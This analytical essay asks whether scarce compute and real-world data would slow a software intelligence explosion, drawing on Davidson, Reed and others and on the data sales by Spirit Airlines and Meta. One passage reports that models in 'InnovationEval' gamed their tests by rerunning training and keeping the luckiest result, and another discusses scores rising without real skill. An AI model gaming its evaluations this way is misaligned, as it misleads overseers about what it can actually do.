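Some estimates of r may be too high because many new methods, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, this extra benefit would mostly disappear.

In September, Davidson considered whether progress would be half as fast if training computation did not grow. That would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion. In the example, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last. Even if the first doubling still took six months, ten doublings would take more than 17 years. Davidson classes this as a shortage of computing power, since it would happen no matter how much data the company had.

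By 26 November Davidson thought the effect was probably small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress. One example, with invented numbers, goes as follows:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
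2. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company also tests the new methods at 10^25 FLOP. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the true gain is 2.5 times.

Computation grew only threefold between the two models, so the error is limited. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which would make the error even smaller. A study that used today's scale to compare today's methods with those of ten years ago would exaggerate the gain much more.

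This is a good reason to trust companies' own recent figures more than long historical trends. It is weaker support for the published estimates of r, which draw on records from years of rapid growth in computation. In Davidson's example, the true gain is about a quarter smaller than the apparent one when measured in doublings. Even an error of that size would lower an r of 1.5 to 1.14, and ten doublings would take about 42 months instead of 26. An r of 1.2 would fall below 1. Companies could settle the question by publishing the comparison in step 3, as Davidson asks them to.

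### How long a delay do people expect?

Forecasters disagree about whether the loop would sustain itself and about how much scarce data would slow it. In the November debate hosted by Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress speeds up. That inefficiency is what makes scarce data a handicap, and in his view AI researchers would fix it.

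Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. Erdil doubts whether AI systems can keep finding large improvements with fixed chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and considers the current evidence too weak for high confidence.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is just strong enough. Published central estimates are much higher, between 0.8 and 4 according to Tadepalli. If Naam is right, the loop would die out even with unlimited data. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

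Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) comes closest to predicting a growing handicap. It argues that adding AI agents and chips to a problem produces more repetition and waste. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert therefore expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential. If linear progress on a capability index means doublings of constant length, then at an r of 1.5 these losses would have to grow by about 26% per doubling. Lambert made this prediction in March, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding is evidence against a large slowdown from these losses so far, but people were still directing most of the research.

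Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect obstacles to eventually turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but think nobody knows when. They think companies may get past a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly by having AI systems learn from their own experience in simulations and the real world.

An earlier forecast from Davidson's institute, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. If scarce data slowed the explosion by Davidson's factor of two, three years of progress would take up to two years, which is still faster than today.

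Tom Reed estimates a much longer delay of several years, Transformer reports. Adding three years to the example's 26 months would make the ten doublings take 2.4 times as long. But Reed's estimate covers a broader process that includes making chips and running companies, so some of the delay would come after AI systems had already become very good at AI research.

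## Would faster AI research carry over to fields with little data?

An AI system could be better than anyone at AI research and still be a poor nurse, salesperson or chip engineer. In May 2026 Reed argued that we should expect this if AI companies automate their own research first. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems get good at what they practise. For example, models could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while coming nowhere near practising law.
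2. AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most jobs. People have left descriptions, commentary and advice, but few records of anyone doing the work.
3. Better sample efficiency doesn't fix this, because a model can't learn from examples that don't exist.
4. Simulation doesn't fix it either. AI researchers can't check a simulation of a job they don't understand, and some of the information doesn't exist yet, such as whether customers will want a product that nobody has offered them.
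5. AI systems will therefore learn most jobs only once people use them throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed illustrates the second step with the card game Dominion. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the game because the web has plenty of it, but that doesn't make Claude good at winning. Reed admits to partly guessing what data the companies hold, but is fairly confident that no company could tell which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

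The first step is too strong if taken literally. Practice at one task can improve performance at closely related ones, as the compass-direction experiment showed. Reed's evidence is mostly about how companies behave. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model, and that work would be unnecessary if models generalised well.

That work is feasible, though. The US government's classification lists 867 occupations. If models had 100 such failures in each, fixing them all at a week each would take about 1,700 engineers a year. Finding the failures is harder, because someone has to watch a model attempt the job.

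The point about customers comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no single person has. But human managers don't know customers' future preferences either. A company that invents a new drink tries it in a few shops first, and an AI manager could do the same. Not knowing these preferences may limit how far AI can surpass people at running a business, but it doesn't stop AI from matching them. Jobs such as repairing boilers hardly depend on unknown preferences.

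### Better scores without better skills

Reed calls the likely result of isolated self-improvement a "Goodhart Singularity". AI systems in a data centre would keep raising their scores on their own tests and appear to approach superintelligence, but the improvement would not carry over to the outside world. A test of restaurant management, for example, can't replace opening a restaurant and seeing whether customers come back.

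The share of the improvement that is real would depend on the tests. Suppose AI researchers try thousands of changes to a training method, and each change has one effect that carries over to real jobs and another that appears only in the test score. If the two effects are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same standard deviation, about half of the apparent gain from the top-scoring changes is real. If the standard deviation of the test-only effects is three times as large, only a tenth is real.

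In both cases the systems still get better at real jobs, but by less than their scores suggest. Reed's warning holds in full only if test scores and real skill are almost unrelated. AI systems doing research could weaken the link between scores and skill by exploiting their tests, as the models in InnovationEval did when they reran training and kept the luckiest result. Trying a few of the changes in real jobs would reveal the problem, but that requires some contact with the outside world.

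### Do learning methods transfer?

In September, Davidson replied in the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks that people who argue as Reed does confuse trained networks with the methods that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. In Davidson's account, AI researchers would develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. A system would then use that method to learn each job from real data, so the researchers wouldn't have to teach it every job inside the data centre.

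AlphaZero shows that a method can transfer to new problems without needing any less data. The program learned each game from scratch, playing 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go.

The transformer, Davidson's second example, was first used for text and now also works for images, sound and robot control. Making it work for images with less data took extra effort. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested it on images in 2020. Trained on about 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than older networks of similar size, and it outperformed them only with 14 million to 300 million. Other researchers later got good results from the smaller set, partly by training on altered copies of each picture.

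Human learning is much better evidence for Davidson's view. Evolution shaped it long before anyone could read or do abstract mathematics, yet people learn to do both from few examples. Davidson adds that AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, because they can aim for transfer, measure it and try again.

But this is only one case. Our ancestors evolved while dealing with tools, weather and other people's intentions, which is the kind of experience Reed thinks an isolated AI would lack. People have also designed jobs, textbooks and software to suit human learners, so it isn't surprising that human learning works well on them.

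Forethought mentions a better example in passing. EfficientZero, a 2021 relative of AlphaZero, reached roughly human scores on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. With little data, a 2024 version beat a leading general-purpose method on 50 of 66 tasks, including control of simulated robots. The method's ability to learn from little data carried over from one kind of task to another, though researchers had to adapt the method first and all the tasks were simulations.

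To find out more, Davidson proposes that a lab develop a learning method on coding and maths, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government IT systems, and on a few physical tasks. The lab should count the examples needed as well as the final score. Suppose a new method cuts the examples needed to learn a programming language from 10,000 to 100. If it cuts the number for an accounting program from 10,000 to 200, its sample efficiency has transferred. If the accounting program still takes 8,000, the method works there, but little of its sample efficiency has transferred.

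Davidson expects AI to match people's sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion, but is unsure that better training from scratch will be enough. Other routes include synthetic data, entirely new kinds of AI and better in-context learning. He thinks better in-context learning would require models to build up "thoughts" in an internal form instead of only in words, and that this is likely to work.

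### Three hundred years of experience

Even a very efficient learner needs some data. Davidson suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year adds up to 333 working years. With 250 working days a year, the recordings would contain the following:

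| How often a worker faces the situation | Examples recorded |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 83,000 |
| Once a month | 4,000 |
| Once a year | 333 |
| Once in ten years | 33 |

The recordings would provide plenty of data for daily tasks, and perhaps enough for yearly ones if AI learns as efficiently as people do. But no recording would show a whole year-long project. Many decisions also take more than four months to prove right or wrong, so someone would have to check the results later.

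Combining several records can help recover the reasoning that a screen recording misses. iFeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of a login fault. A support ticket describes the problem, chat messages show engineers discussing the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code history shows the repair. Surgeons and negotiators leave far fewer records of their reasoning. For highly specialised roles, Davidson expects AI to shadow the one person who does the job, like an apprentice, which would take longer.

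Companies may also reorganise the remaining work once they start using AI, so earlier recordings would go out of date. Reed credits Herbie Bradley with this point.

The cost depends heavily on who sells the data. According to 虎嗅网, a complete record of someone doing a work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). At that price, one record per person per day would cost $117 million for each job and about $100 billion for all 867 occupations, far more than the billions a year that AI companies spend on outside data. Paying volunteers directly could cost much less, about $7 billion in total at $2,000 a month each.

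### Would companies share their records?

A company that hands over its records may help train an AI system that its competitors can also use. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. But he expects the data to become so valuable that an AI company could offer more than the owner could ever earn by keeping it, perhaps paying in shares.

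Owners might still hold out for more. A footnote in the Forethought essay gives the example of three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. Each company could therefore do better by waiting for the other two to sell. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

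Under an exclusive deal, an AI system would learn from one company's data and work only for that company, which would avoid some of these problems. But each system would learn from far fewer people, so whether exclusive deals can work depends on sample efficiency. A company with 20 people in a role produces 20 years of experience a year, so it would need almost 17 years to match Davidson's 333 years. If AI could learn the role from ten years of experience, six months of recording would be enough.

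A market for company records already exists. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, offered the start-up Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another company. Warmly's founder refused this and several similar approaches, iFeng reports. Failed companies are more willing to sell. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes a service that has handled more than 150 data deals for start-ups that are closing down.

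The largest known sale also came from a company that had closed. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google is paying $10 million for records that include about 100 million emails and half a billion Teams messages. That is less than two cents per email or message. Spirit had no business left to protect, so the sale is weak evidence of what a successful airline would charge.

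Brokers now offer companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for their records, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). It is unclear how useful these records are. No company has published tests comparing training on them with the alternatives.

Employees may object even when their company agrees. Meta tried to record its US staff to teach AI agents how people use computers. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access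 the data, including private conversations.

Meta mainly wanted to teach AI basic skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and it hasn't disclosed whether it trained any models on the data. The programme began in Meta's AI unit, so even AI companies can't assume that their staff will agree to be recorded.

Such objections can sometimes be settled. In the Spirit sale, the flight attendants' union dropped its opposition after Google agreed to exclude medical and disciplinary records, remove identifying details and let an independent assessor check the result. But lawmakers in Washington state are promoting a bill that would ban the sale of workplace records even with identifying details removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

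Davidson doubts the law will be a strong barrier, because companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, and training could happen on a company's own systems. A law like Washington's might still stop such training, since the bill's supporters also want to prevent employers from training their own models on workers' messages.

Overall, Davidson guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to avoid doing the same. A year is plausible for office work that is done on computers and gives quick results, but it looks short for jobs where employers have to negotiate with unions, or where it takes years to find out whether the work was good.

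### What AI research needs from outside

Both sides accept that real-world experiments take time. As Transformer points out, an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Both also think AI needs some real-world data. Davidson would use a little to check a learning method and more to teach AI each job, while Reed thinks AI systems must work throughout the economy before they can become superhuman in most fields. AI systems already work in some parts of the economy. One reader of Reed's essay expects companies to keep using AI in the easiest industries first, and AI to generalise better as a result.

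This affects AI research because it depends on more than software. A lack of data on chip making wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion from starting. But if a fixed supply of chips brings r below 1, as Ho and Whitfill's adjustment suggests, progress could keep accelerating only if AI also sped up the production of chips and data centres.

Chip makers have unusually strong reasons to withhold their data. TSMC's manufacturing knowledge is probably its most valuable asset, and few rivals could pressure it to share that knowledge by adopting AI first. Data about building data centres should be easier to get, because AI companies pay for many of the buildings and could make recording the work a condition of the contract. They would still get few complete examples, since a large site takes a year or more to build.

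AI companies already do in-house some of the varied real work they need to compare learning methods. Reed notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. This in-house work may be enough for a company that only wants a better AI researcher.

A company that wants superhuman ability in every field would need more data, which it could get by buying access to other companies' work or running businesses itself. Reed thinks AI companies may do best by taking over one industry at a time, but their progress would then depend on how fast they could build factories and hire workers to learn from.
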